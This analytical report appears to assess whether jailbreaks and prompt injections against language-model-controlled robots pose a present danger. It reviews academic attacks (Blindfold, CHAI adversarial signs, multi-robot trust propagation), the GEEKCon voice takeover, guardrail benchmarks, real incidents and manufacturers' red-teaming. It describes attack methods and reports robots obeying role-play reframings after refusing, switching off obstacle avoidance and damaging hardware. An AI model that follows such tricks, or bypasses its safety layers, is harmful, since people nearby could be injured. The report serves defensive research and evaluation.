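| Plain harmful instructions | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
| Blindfold without the feasibility check | 88.4% | 41.9% | 37% |
| Blindfold without the disguise | 59.8% | 80.1% | 48% |
| Complete Blindfold | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate, because the paper's task success rates for the same model differ slightly between experiments.

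Without the feasibility check, the attack got past the safeguards almost as often but achieved its goal only half as often. This weakens the argument that robots are too limited for a jailbreak to matter. Those limits do make many attacks fail, but an attacker can automate the search for plans the robot can carry out. The more capable models also completed more of the harmful tasks once an attack had got through. Better models could therefore make attacks both rarer and more effective.

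Huang, Yang and colleagues then tried 20 harmful instructions on a real arm, a UFactory xArm 6 controlled by GPT-4o. Eighteen got past the safeguards, and the arm completed 12. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is about 36% to 81%, which is consistent with the simulation results. The arm's built-in safe mode was on. It limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, but it doesn't distinguish people from objects, so a slow movement towards someone's head can stay within the limits.

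For safety, the team used a toy and water but told the model they were a person and a toxic liquid. The model's decisions are probably a fair guide to what it would do with a person there, but clipping a toy's hair with a gripper doesn't show how badly a person would have been hurt. The team also supplied the positions of the objects so that errors in the cameras' distance estimates would not affect the result. This makes sense in a study of planning, but a robot in a home kitchen has to locate objects itself, and some of the 12 successes might have failed there.

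### Signs and voices

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could use prompt injection to steer a drone or a vehicle by putting a misleading sign in front of its camera. Most of the resulting actions, such as landing or driving on, are things the machine does every day, so the attacker doesn't have to overcome a refusal and only needs the model to mistake the sign for an instruction.

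The sign's appearance mattered as well as its wording. In one example, a driving model correctly ignored a sign and chose to stop for pedestrians, but chose to proceed when the team changed only the sign's colours. CHAI therefore searches automatically for a good combination of wording, colour, font, size and position. It looks for signs that work from many viewpoints, because the attacker can't know exactly which picture the camera will take.

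In simulation, the attack succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving system and 72.8% against a drone choosing a place to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the best result was at least 87%. These are best cases, and Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system prompt and can practise on the same model beforehand. That is plausible, since the RoboPAIR team extracted a system prompt from a commercial robot, but it would take preparation, perhaps days of it. The planted instructions that theproductionagent tested in simulation had no effect, so casual signs may fail where optimised ones succeed.

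The demonstration closest to a stranger taking over a commercial robot took place in late 2025 at GEEKCon, a security competition in Shanghai. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security research group DARKNAVY used a spoken command to take control of a Unitree humanoid costing about 100,000 yuan ($14,200), then used it to take over other robots. They exploited a flaw in the humanoid's built-in AI agent. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* describes takeovers by voice or wireless link.

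Winsome Marketing's *Chinese Researchers Hack Humanoid Robots With Voice Commands* adds that one of the other robots was offline and that a hijacked robot struck a mannequin on stage. Both details are important, but a marketing company's blog is a weak source for them. If they are right, the attack spread between robots without a network and ended in a physical strike, which none of the academic tests above achieved.

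In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, the same researchers, Qu, Xu and Xiao, report that prompt injection against the AI agent in Unitree's robots let them run their own programs with full administrator rights. The GEEKCon demonstration probably used the same flaw or a similar one. If so, the attack began as a prompt injection and became a conventional system compromise. An attacker with administrator rights no longer has to get commands past the model, and can probably switch off any safety layer that consists only of software on the robot.

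Both sides can use this result. The team got in by talking to the robot, and that may be the only way into a robot without a network connection, which helps answer the argument that attackers always have an easier method. However, a manufacturer would do more good by restricting what the agent's programs may do than by improving its refusal training. The same presentation covers flaws in Bluetooth, radio links and the cloud service, including one that let the team take over any Unitree G1 connected to the internet. An attacker who knew about that flaw could take over a connected G1 without speaking to it.

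A demonstration on stage shows that the attack can work on that machine, but it doesn't give a success rate. If the attack exploits a flaw in the product's software, one demonstration is often enough to show that other units are vulnerable, because units with the same software will usually have the same flaw.

### What guardrails change

Most of the academic attacks were tested only against the model's own refusals or a simple check on the prompt. A manufacturer could add a guardrail, a separate program that inspects requests, plans or movements and blocks the dangerous ones. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails in simulated homes, using 300 harmful and 300 safe household tasks and five attacks: the automated attacks RoboPAIR and POEX, and the three from *BadRobot*.

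An attack counted as successful only if the harmful outcome occurred in the simulation, for example if something caught fire. Without a guardrail, 47.74% of attacks on a robot that used GPT-4o succeeded. RoboPAIR succeeded in 49.66% of attempts, about half its 2024 rate. The tasks were different and the definition of success was stricter, so the drop doesn't show that models have become safer. The simulated robot also completed only 64.77% of the safe tasks, so its limited ability to carry out tasks may account for a good part of the failed attacks.

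The strongest guardrail, RoboSafe, checks every movement just before the robot makes it. It cut harmful outcomes to 5.75%, but it also blocked 91% of the safe requests, and the robot completed only 11.33% of the safe tasks. RoboSafe prevented about 88% of the harm but also 83% of the useful work, a loss few customers would accept.

Llama Guard 3 Vision, a general-purpose safety filter, offered a better trade-off. When it read only the text of each request, before any planning began, harmful outcomes fell to 20.10%. It blocked just 2.68% of safe requests and added almost nothing to the running time. When it was also given the camera image, harmful outcomes rose to 28.55%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of a normal living room makes the filter less likely to detect warning signs in the text. Safeguards may still need to take account of what is in front of the robot, but adding a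 picture to an existing filter is not enough.

On these figures, a manufacturer could more than halve the success rate of known attacks with little loss of usefulness. Reducing it to near zero with current guardrails would make the robot nearly useless. Attackers would also adapt their methods to whichever guardrail a product used, but the attacks tested here were not adapted in this way.

A newer model doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone talks to one robot in a simulated team and gradually wins its trust, and that robot passes unsafe instructions on to the others. GPT-5.1 had a perfect security score when the researchers tested it on harmful requests adapted from *BadRobot*, but the longer attack still got robots to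 leave their assigned zones in a simulated warehouse.

Its "obedience" score against GPT-5.1 was 0.77. This score measures how often the messages that the robot accepted led to a forbidden action. It leaves out the messages the robot rejected, so it isn't an attack success rate. The comparison with the perfect security score is still informative, because a product that refuses every request on a fixed list may obey a patient attacker. A manufacturer that reports only fixed-list results has therefore shown little about how its product handles such an attacker.

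### Test conditions and product conditions

The tests fall short of a robot in use in different ways:

| Condition | Tests that met it, at least in part | Tests that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A product as sold | RoboPAIR on the Go2; the Unitree humanoid at GEEKCon, according to press accounts | The Jackal with its academic planner; the arms in the *BadRobot* and Blindfold tests; all simulations |
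| A recent model | Yeke and colleagues' test of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview; GPT-5.1 in the simulated warehouse | GPT-3.5 on the Go2; GPT-4o on the Jackal, on the Blindfold arm and in most of the guardrail results |
| Safety layers switched on | The Blindfold arm, with limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles | The Go2 collision test in which the model switched off obstacle avoidance |
| Access that a stranger could have | Speech in *BadRobot*; signs in CHAI, if the attacker knows the system prompt | The Go2 through its owner's phone app; Dolphins with the complete program |
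| A blow that could injure | The mannequin at GEEKCon, if the report is accurate | The Go2's requested movements; the toys in the Blindfold test |

No single test clearly combined a product as sold, a recent model and working safety layers. The GEEKCon demonstration comes closest, but its hijacker had administrator rights. That tests safety layers differently from a jailbreak, because a jailbroken model has to work within them.

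The Go2 result supports three of the premises for one product: a language model chose the movements, the attack worked on the robot as sold, and the robot could carry out the commands. It does not show that anyone except the owner can talk to the robot, or that injury would follow. *BadRobot* and Blindfold add to the evidence that robots can carry out commands from a tricked model, and the arm test is modest evidence that speed limits alone don't prevent harm.

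CHAI supports the premise that strangers can reach a robot's language input, at least on machines that act on what they read, and GEEKCon supports it for speech. GEEKCon also shows one plausible reason for attackers to prefer words, which is that the robot may be offline. The guardrail study is some evidence against the premise that attacks work on products, but only for products whose makers have installed a good filter, and it doesn't show how many have.

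### A more decisive test

A better demonstration would be expensive but not technically difficult. A team with no stake in the result would buy several current robots that take spoken orders, install the latest updates and keep the factory settings. Like a visitor, the attackers would have only their voices, printed signs and whatever they could learn about the product in advance. Dummies with force sensors would replace people. For each attempt, the team would record whether the model ordered the action, whether the robot completed it and how hard it hit the dummy.

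Because results cluster by task, the team should try different tasks rather than repeat the same ones. If 60 different tasks with one attempt each produced no damaging blow, the zero-event bound on the true rate would be about 5% for tasks of that kind. If the 60 attempts were instead split into five attempts at each of 12 tasks, and repeats of a task always gave the same result, the bound would be about 22%.

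The team should also try to produce the same movements with plain, innocent orders. If "walk forward" produces the same blow as an elaborate jailbreak, the problem is the robot's obstacle avoidance, and the jailbreak added nothing. If only the jailbreak produces the blow, for example by getting the model to switch off a safety layer, the model's refusals were protecting people, so their failure matters.

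If jailbroken robots from several manufacturers struck damaging blows, that would be strong evidence of a present danger. It would support the claims that the attack works on commercial products, that robots can carry out the orders, and that harm follows despite the safety layers. It would be evidence against a present danger if a strong attack adapted to each robot kept failing, or if it succeeded but every collision was only a soft bump. Either result would be reliable only until a software update changed the model or the list of functions it can call.

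How much either result should change a reader's mind depends on how likely each side thought it was. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who see a present danger put the chance of at least one damaging blow in such a test at 80%, and sceptics put it at 20%. A blow would then support the first view with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the absence of one would support the sceptics with the same ratio. That is only moderate evidence, but it is far stronger than another jailbreak of an old Go2 would provide.

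## What counts as an attack in the wild

Laboratories can't measure how often people try to jailbreak robots in use, so any estimate has to start from real incidents. Videos of robots kicking or burning people are easy to find, and news sites often call these incidents attacks. An incident has to pass five tests to count as direct evidence in the dispute about robot jailbreaks.

1. The robot was deployed, meaning that its owner or operator had put it to ordinary use. A public performance can be ordinary use, but a development test is not. A sales record and the operator's account of the robot's job would usually settle this.
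2. There was an adversary, someone who wanted the robot to do what it should not do. A confession or messages planning the act would show this, and so would a log in which the same forbidden request appears in several wordings.
3. Neither the owner nor the operator had agreed to the attempt. A complaint to the police or the manufacturer is good evidence, because people rarely report their own stunts.
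4. The attacker's words caused the action. A prompt log should show the words reaching the model, and an action log should show the model ordering the movement in response. The best proof would be a manufacturer that confirms the logs and reproduces the result on the same software.
5. The robot did something physical, such as moving, stopping when people needed it, or pointing its camera at someone. Video, motor records or an operator's report can establish this. Nobody needs to have been hurt.

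A video can show that an incident meets the fifth test, but rarely that it meets the fourth. If a man shouts at a robot and it lunges at him, the footage looks the same whether the model followed his command, a hidden operator pressed a button, or the robot lost its balance.

The third test leaves out owners who misuse their own robots. An owner who talks his robot into spying on a neighbour has consented, although the neighbour would call it an attack. The 2024 jailbreak of the Unitree Go2 demonstrated this kind of misuse most directly, because it went through the owner's phone app. A count of attacks in the wild should list such cases separately, using the victim's consent as the test instead of the owner's.

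### Nine well-known incidents

| Incident | Deployed | Adversary | No consent | Words as cause | Physical effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot that shot a presenter, 2025 | No | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Flamethrower robot dog | Arguably | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Humanoid in a Russian shop, 2026 | Yes, unless staged | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
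| Unitree H1 at a festival, 2025 | Yes | None reported | Does not arise | None reported | Yes |
| Unitree H1 in a test, 2025 | No | None reported | Does not arise | None reported | Yes |
| Unitree G1 that kicked its operator, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Robot that kicked a child in Urumqi, 2026 | Yes | None reported | Does not arise | None reported | Yes |
| Voice takeover at GEEKCon, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

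Only the Ecovacs case clearly involved attackers who acted without consent, and they did not use language to control the robots. Words probably caused the movement in two other cases, the filmed shooting and the GEEKCon demonstration, but the people in charge arranged both.

Hackers hijacked Ecovacs vacuums in at least three homes within about a week in May 2024. New York Post's *Hacked robot vacuums hurl racial slurs at shocked owners* (2024) reports that Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television when his Deebot X2 started making noises. He compared the sound to a broken-up radio signal, according to Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs*. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* describes two more cases. On the day Swenson moved his vacuum to his garage, another X2 chased a dog around a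 home in Los Angeles while strangers shouted abuse through its loudspeaker. Five days later, a vacuum in El Paso shouted racial slurs until its owners unplugged it. All three articles rely on ABC News in Australia, so they count as one source, though it is detailed and names a victim.

OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) reports that Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. ABC had also taken over a nearby Ecovacs robot through Bluetooth. Either method would be a conventional hack.

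This case is good evidence that some people will take over a stranger's robot just to frighten or insult the household. It is weaker evidence about which method they would choose if they could also use a jailbreak. Nothing in the reports suggests that these vacuums had a language model whose refusals the hijackers had to bypass, so they may never have had that choice.

### Stunts in front of a camera

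In December 2025, the YouTube channel InsideAI published a video in which a humanoid robot shot its presenter, Jason Howell, in the chest with a BB gun. According to PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*, the robot was apparently a Unitree G1 supplied by a robotics dealer, and the model was ChatGPT. The robot first refused several times and said it could not harm him. When Howell reframed the request as role play, it fired at once.

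This looks like the pattern from the laboratory, where a reworded follow-up often succeeded after a refusal. But Howell was the presenter, the attacker and the target, and he had agreed to all of it. The evidence on the fourth test is also weaker than the video makes it seem. A human helped send commands to the robot, although PC Gamer says this person did not interfere with the model's instructions. Without logs, viewers can't tell what instructions the model produced, what the helper did, or how many takes came before the published one.

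The flamethrower robot dog is a weaker case. ASSET Center mentions a YouTuber who used a voice command to make the Thermonator, a flamethrower mounted on a Go2, shoot flames at him. Dexerto's *IShowSpeed gets "roasted" on stream by $100,000 robot dog* probably describes the same stunt. In that article, the streamer IShowSpeed told the robot to bark, but it shot flames instead, and his fire-resistant trousers briefly caught fire.

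If Dexerto's account is right, he did not ask for fire, so there was no harmful request for a model to refuse. A misunderstood command, an arranged cue or a person with a remote control could explain what happened. The last explanation is easy to believe because the Thermonator comes with a first-person-view controller like those used for drones, according to The War Zone's *Meet The Flamethrowing Robodog Named Thermonator*. The event shows that a robot on sale to the public can burn somebody, but not that a language model made the decision.

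### The shop robot in Saratov

Late in the summer of 2026, a video from an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov spread around the world. A customer offers his hand to a humanoid the shop presents as a consultant named Semyon. When it doesn't respond, he pushes it lightly, and it advances on him, swinging its arms and kicking. Employees step in, and one grabs it from behind. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* says nobody reported injuries and lists possible causes, including the robot trying to regain its balance, a sensor fault, remote control and a staged promotion.

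The footage may have been promotional. The shop, Volga Store, published it itself. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* quotes the shop's post, which jokes that the robot was undergoing an emotional restart and that the customer might have left with a new iPhone. The shop often uses the robot in advertising, including a series of videos about the robot's dates. Jin (2026), in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, notes that a woman behind the counter hardly reacted to the fight.

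The dates also don't match. Mint reports that the shop posted the footage on Monday, 31 August, but Aktuálně.cz quotes a Wednesday post that dates the incident to the day before. This could be a reporting error or a loosely written joke, but an investigator would want the original security recording.

Even if the fight was genuine, the case fails the fourth test. The customer pushed the robot, but no account describes him giving it an instruction.

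### Accidents that the press called attacks

Two incidents with the Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, drew similar headlines in 2025. At a festival in Tianjin in February, an H1 lunged at a visitor who had put out a hand to greet it. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes this to a programming or sensor error. In footage that circulated in May, an H1 thrashed during a test and knocked over the computer that controlled it. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes those movements to badly tuned software meant to restore the robot's balance.

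Neither explanation comes with a manufacturer's report. Failure First, a research project on failures of physical AI, says that Unitree made no public statement about the May incident. It also suggests unauthorised access as a possible cause, because researchers have found serious security flaws in Unitree's robots. Such flaws make unauthorised access possible, but they aren't evidence that anyone used them that day, and a balance fault can occur during a test without an intruder. On what is known, both incidents fail the second and fourth tests and the May incident also fails the first, though logs could change these results.

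In the summer of 2026, a robot performing martial arts in a botanical garden in Urumqi hit a child in the stomach with a roundhouse kick. *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine *Monitor*, describes it as an accident. Accidents like this help show how badly a robot can hurt someone, but not how often people try to make one do it.

### How incidents enter the databases

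Two public collections are the obvious places to look for a qualifying case. They work very differently, and neither was designed to answer this question.

Human editors run the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says the database was partly inspired by the CVE programme, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and then held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. A report is a source, such as a news article, and an incident is the editors' short account of the event. The Ecovacs hijackings share a single entry, Incident 842, so the number of entries doesn't show how many robots were attacked.

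The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They record allegations without judging whether every claim is true, which is why the title of Incident 842 includes "reportedly" and "allegedly".

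The editors' question is broader than the fourth test because a robot's AI may contribute to an accident even when nobody has said anything to it. The basic incident fields also don't include the attacker's route. The guide lists attackers, employers and schools as possible "deployers" of a system, so a researcher can't use that field alone to tell owners from intruders. The researcher therefore has to read each candidate incident in full.

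Under the guide's rule on near harm, editors count an event if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. They usually don't count it if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended. A search of the incidents could therefore miss a successful jailbreak that a force limit stopped in time, though the jailbreak might appear as an "issue", the database's category for hazards without a harmful event.

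AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise incidents and sort them by type of harm. This automation is less of a problem for identifying attacks in the wild, as long as researchers check the attached reports.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, or AIM. Its entries come from the press and language models write most of what a visitor reads. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process:

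1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those tagged with AI topics.
2. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them wins.
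4. Another model writes the title, summary, type of harm and other details from the three top-ranked articles.
5. The software compares the summary with the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether they describe the same event.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Its process follows each event for about four days, so later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. This may be why the Ecovacs entry is dated January 2025, eight months after the hijackings. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper based on these data, sensibly treats them as a record of media coverage.

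### What a machine-written label can get wrong

The OECD's entry on the Saratov robot, *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store*, lists the harm as physical injury, although Mint found no reported injuries. According to the entry's explanation, the robot's humanoid form and behaviour imply that it was at least partly autonomous. The entry classifies the event as an AI incident even though the explanation notes that someone may have been controlling the robot remotely. Neither the summary nor the explanation mentions the possibility that the shop staged the scene.

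The same event also seems to appear by mistake in an unrelated entry. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) is about a robot conference in Beijing, but the explanation of its label describes a robot store attendant that reacted aggressively to a push. Someone counting entries with violent robots could count Saratov twice.

For anyone studying causes, the most serious kind of error is misreporting what controlled the robot, as a kick in December 2025 shows. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes the robot's actions as autonomous or semi-autonomous. But according to Notebookcheck, which describes what appears to be the same clip, the robot was copying the movements of a man in a motion-capture suit. It missed a turn, copied his next kick and hit him in the groin. When he sank to his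 knees in pain, the robot copied that too.

AIM is still useful despite these mistakes. It picks up stories from many countries within days, and its definitions of harm are public. But the word "attack" in a title usually comes from the headlines and doesn't show whether there was an attacker. AIM could also miss a real attack. If a robot obeyed a planted sign and the first articles called this a glitch, AIM would probably list it as a malfunction.

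### VicOne's count of more than 20

A count from the security company VicOne seems to measure the threat more directly. In a press release for an event at DEF CON, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas in August 2026, VicOne said its research laboratory had tracked more than 20 public "Physical AI security incidents and vulnerability disclosures" over the previous 18 months.

The release doesn't list the incidents and disclosures or give the number of each. An incident is something that happened to a robot, while a disclosure may mean only that researchers found and reported a flaw. Disclosures alone could easily make up the total, since the AI-assisted study of three consumer robots reported 38 flaws without any attack by an outsider. "Physical AI" is also a wider category than robots controlled by language models. VicOne's figure could include anywhere from zero to more than 20 attacks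 in the wild, and even if there were more than 20, possibly none went through a language channel.

VicOne also has a reason to prefer a large total, because it sells security software to the car industry and is now extending that business to robots. It is a subsidiary of the security company Trend Micro. It was advertising a contest in which up to 80 teams attacked simulated robots. Although VicOne warns about prompt injection, only one of the contest's six areas was explicitly about it. The others covered poisoned models, misleading images, cloud services, communication protocols and the robot's built-in software.

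The count may well be accurate for what it covers, but to be useful here, VicOne would have to publish the date, product, victim and route of attack for each entry. Applying the five tests to 20 entries would then take an afternoon or two.

### Searching for a case that passes

None of the nine incidents in the table passes all five tests. But these are well-known cases and don't come from a systematic search of either database, so a qualifying attack may still have happened by October 2026.

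A proper search would combine "robot", "humanoid", "robot dog", "drone" and "delivery robot" with "jailbreak", "prompt injection", "voice command", "hijacked" and "tricked". It should include product names, since a local newspaper may never use a technical term. Chinese and Russian searches are essential because several of the incidents above were first made public in those languages. The search should cover issues as well as incidents in the AI Incident Database. In AIM, the searcher would have to open the articles behind each entry and ignore the machine-written cause.

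A report of "none found" would need to give the search date, languages and terms, and the number of entries that someone read. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell a careful search from a quick one. Even a careful search covers only events that reached the press or a database.

### One verified case, and several

A single case that passed all five tests would refute the claim that robot jailbreaks happen only in laboratories. In MITRE's terms, the technique would move from demonstrated to realized. The case would show that someone could reach a robot's language channel, had a reason to use it and got a physical result from the same robot. It would not show how often such attacks happen or that the next attempt would cause injury.

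How far it should shift opinion depends on what people expected. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone who considers the threat realistic expects three verified cases a year, and a sceptic expects one every ten years. If cases occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 95% on the first view and 10% on the second:

(1 − *e*⁻³) / (1 − *e*⁻⁰·¹) ≈ 10

The likelihood ratio is about 10, which is higher than the decisive laboratory test with dummies would have given with the figures in that example. The chances of at least three cases in the year are about 58% and 0.015%, a ratio of over 3,000. At that point, the possibility that some of the verified cases are hoaxes would matter more than the exact number.

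The calculation for three cases assumes they are independent. The three reported Ecovacs hijackings took place within days of one another, and the same people may have carried them out. Three robot jailbreaks by the same attacker would be closer to one case than to three. A convincing pattern would involve different attackers, places and manufacturers. Copycats who repeat a method from a popular video would not be independent either, but they would do real harm, and their success would show that the attack takes little skill.

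A pattern would also let investigators estimate the number of attempts. In the formula for expected harm, the number of incidents with a physical effect is *N* × *a* × *s* × *x*, which leaves out only the last factor, the chance that a completed action causes harm. Suppose investigators verify ten cases in a year among 10,000 robots, and 45% of attempts succeed and produce the intended movement, as in the earlier example. That implies about 22 attempts, or roughly one for every 450 robots. With only ten cases, chance alone would allow anything from about 11 to 41 attempts. The real number would be higher if some attacks went unrecorded.

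The details of each case would matter as much as the number of cases. If attackers who had the robot's password still chose to talk it into doing harm, that would weaken the argument that easier methods make jailbreaks pointless. If every attacker was a visitor or passer-by with no other way in, the argument would still hold for people who had one, and manufacturers would know to start by securing the robots that take orders from strangers.

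## What manufacturers' own red-teaming could show

A manufacturer can pay people to attack its robots, give them logs that outsiders never see, and fix the flaws they find before the product goes on sale. Full results from such tests would fill much of the gap that incident databases leave. Google DeepMind, which develops models for robots, has published several documents that touch on adversarial testing, but its model cards for two of its newest robot models don't report how often testers succeeded in prompting a robot to make a harmful movement.

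### What counts as a red-team result

A robot red-team result is a count of how often authorised attackers made a particular robot misbehave. It is usable only if the manufacturer reports which robot and software version were tested, what access the attackers had, how many attempts they made and what counted as success. For the delivery robot ordered to stay out of the chemistry laboratory, the result might be that visitors using only speech and printed signs got it through the door in 4 of 200 attempts.

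Other kinds of test can look much the same in a press release:

| Kind of test | What it would involve for the delivery robot | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety benchmark | The model answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether to enter a room with a warning sign | Whether someone who keeps rewording a request could change the answer |
| Penetration test | Testers look for open network pages, weak passwords and other ways into the software | Whether anyone could talk the model into misbehaving |
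| Functional-safety certificate | An assessor checks that protective functions such as the emergency stop are reliable, even when a part fails | Harm that never triggers a stop, such as spying |
| Capture-the-flag contest | Competitors score points by solving puzzles that the organisers built on a copy of the robot | How often the same attacks would work on the product |

Certificates are probably the easiest to misread, because they contain the word "safety". *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) is a feasibility study of what certification would involve for a Unitree G1 that moves small cubes between two stations in a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guards the side where people can walk in. If someone walks through it, a fail-safe controller sends the robot a stop signal rather than cutting its power, presumably because a two-legged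 robot would fall over without power. This arrangement could stop a jailbroken robot as well as a malfunctioning one, but it doesn't show how easily someone could jailbreak the robot.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, make the same point about the ISO standards for industrial and personal-care robots, which cover collision forces, emergency stops and limits on movement but don't test whether a robot recognises an order it should decline. Eide and Holt work on a competing certification scheme, so they have a reason to stress the gap, but their description fits the Unitree study.

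### What only the manufacturer can measure

The team that jailbroke the Unitree Go2 in 2024 had to guess which language model the robot used, but Unitree's engineers could have looked this up. A manufacturer can also match each sentence spoken to the robot with the plan the model wrote, the commands the motors received and the moment a safety layer intervened.

*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source testing framework that shows what a good log contains. For each trial, the framework records the set-up, everything the model observed, every batch of actions and the reason the trial ended. It also passes each action through guards that can change or reject it before the robot acts. Outside researchers can build this around their own robot arm, but they may not have access to the records or guards on a finished product.

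Manufacturers control the safety layers, so their testers can run the same attack with the layers on and off. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. How well the layers work together depends on whether they fail at the same time. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the model in 10% of attempts and obstacle avoidance misses 10% of collisions. If these failures are independent, 1% of attempts end in a collision. If the jailbroken model can also switch off obstacle avoidance, as on the Go2, the figure could be close to 10%.

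An outsider who counts only collisions can't tell a model that rarely fails from a weak model with a strong safety layer. The difference matters when an update replaces either the model or the safety layer. But testing with the safety layer off has risks. Leet and colleagues cite a separate evaluation of a robot controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That evaluation stopped after the model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

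Manufacturers can also test a model before its release, while an outside team that takes half a year to test and publish may be describing a model that nobody can use any more. Yeke and colleagues' 81% attack success rate, for example, was for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists that model's release as April 2026 and its planned shutdown by Google as 31 August.

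### Google's reports and the ASIMOV benchmark

*Gemini Robotics* (March 2025), a Google report, describes a test in which models answered questions from ASIMOV, a collection of safety questions about pictures and written scenarios, some of which come from records of real injuries. A hostile prompt told a model to swap its ideas of desirable and undesirable. The answers got worse, and Google found that further training and a written "constitution" of rules could reduce the damage. The attack used language, but the prompt was fixed, and the test measured answers to questions without requiring a robot to carry anything out.

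Google evidently considered jailbreaks when it built the ASIMOV collection. TensorFlow's *asimov multimodal manual val* lists the field names for one ASIMOV set of 59 examples, including a prompt variant with "antijail" in its name that was probably meant to resist jailbreaking. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (June 2025) lists "novel jailbreaking techniques for robotics foundation models" among the risks of misuse. The card recommends several layers of protection but reports no test of such techniques.

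The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, mainly tests whether models understand danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) turned injury reports and robots' operating limits into text, images and videos. A model might have to recognise that a box is too heavy for the robot, or that the robot shouldn't hand hot coffee to a child. According to Eide and Holt's summary of the main result, every leading model of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke the robot's constraints in at least 30% of cases when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together.

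Those models are no longer the newest, and nobody was trying to trick them. A high rate of ordinary errors is a reason to worry about accidents. It also complicates a jailbreak test, because some apparently successful attacks would be mistakes the model would have made anyway.

For the next generation, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that adversarial testing found "strong compliance" with Google's content policies, which cover areas such as hate speech, sexual content and the disclosure of personal information. A robot could comply with these policies in everything it says and still follow a visitor into the chemistry laboratory. Google also said it was developing automated red-teaming to look for weaknesses in its robot models continuously and at scale.

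On 30 July 2026, Google announced three models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans tasks and talks to people, while the other two turn instructions into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner's model card, reports that ER 2 complies with the content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model it is based on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the card for the smallest model, describes safety evaluations and red-teaming on specific robots. The testers tracked collision rates, quality of motion and robustness in unfamiliar conditions. The card gives no figures for these and doesn't mention whether the red team used hostile instructions.

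| Document | Adversarial language | Tested on | Result reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Gemini Robotics*, March 2025 | One prompt that reverses good and bad | Questions in text and images | Worse answers, which training and written rules could mitigate |
| Google, On-Device card, June 2025 | Named as a risk | No test described | None |
| *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, October 2025 | Attempts to get forbidden content | Dialogue | "Strong compliance" |
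| Google DeepMind, ER 2 card, July 2026 | Not described | Compliance with content policies | Similar to Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Google DeepMind, On-Device 2 card, July 2026 | Not described, though the card mentions red-teaming | Specific robots | None |

Google adds in the On-Device 2 card that the model avoids the usual content risks because it produces actions and no text. That is true of hate speech, but a robot jailbreak causes harm through the robot's actions.

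The planner's safety scores improved in 2026. ER 2 followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time, compared with 47.2% for ER 1.6, and scored 93.0% on detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1%. Utomo, who writes for a company that sells customer-service software, copied these figures from Google's launch chart. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

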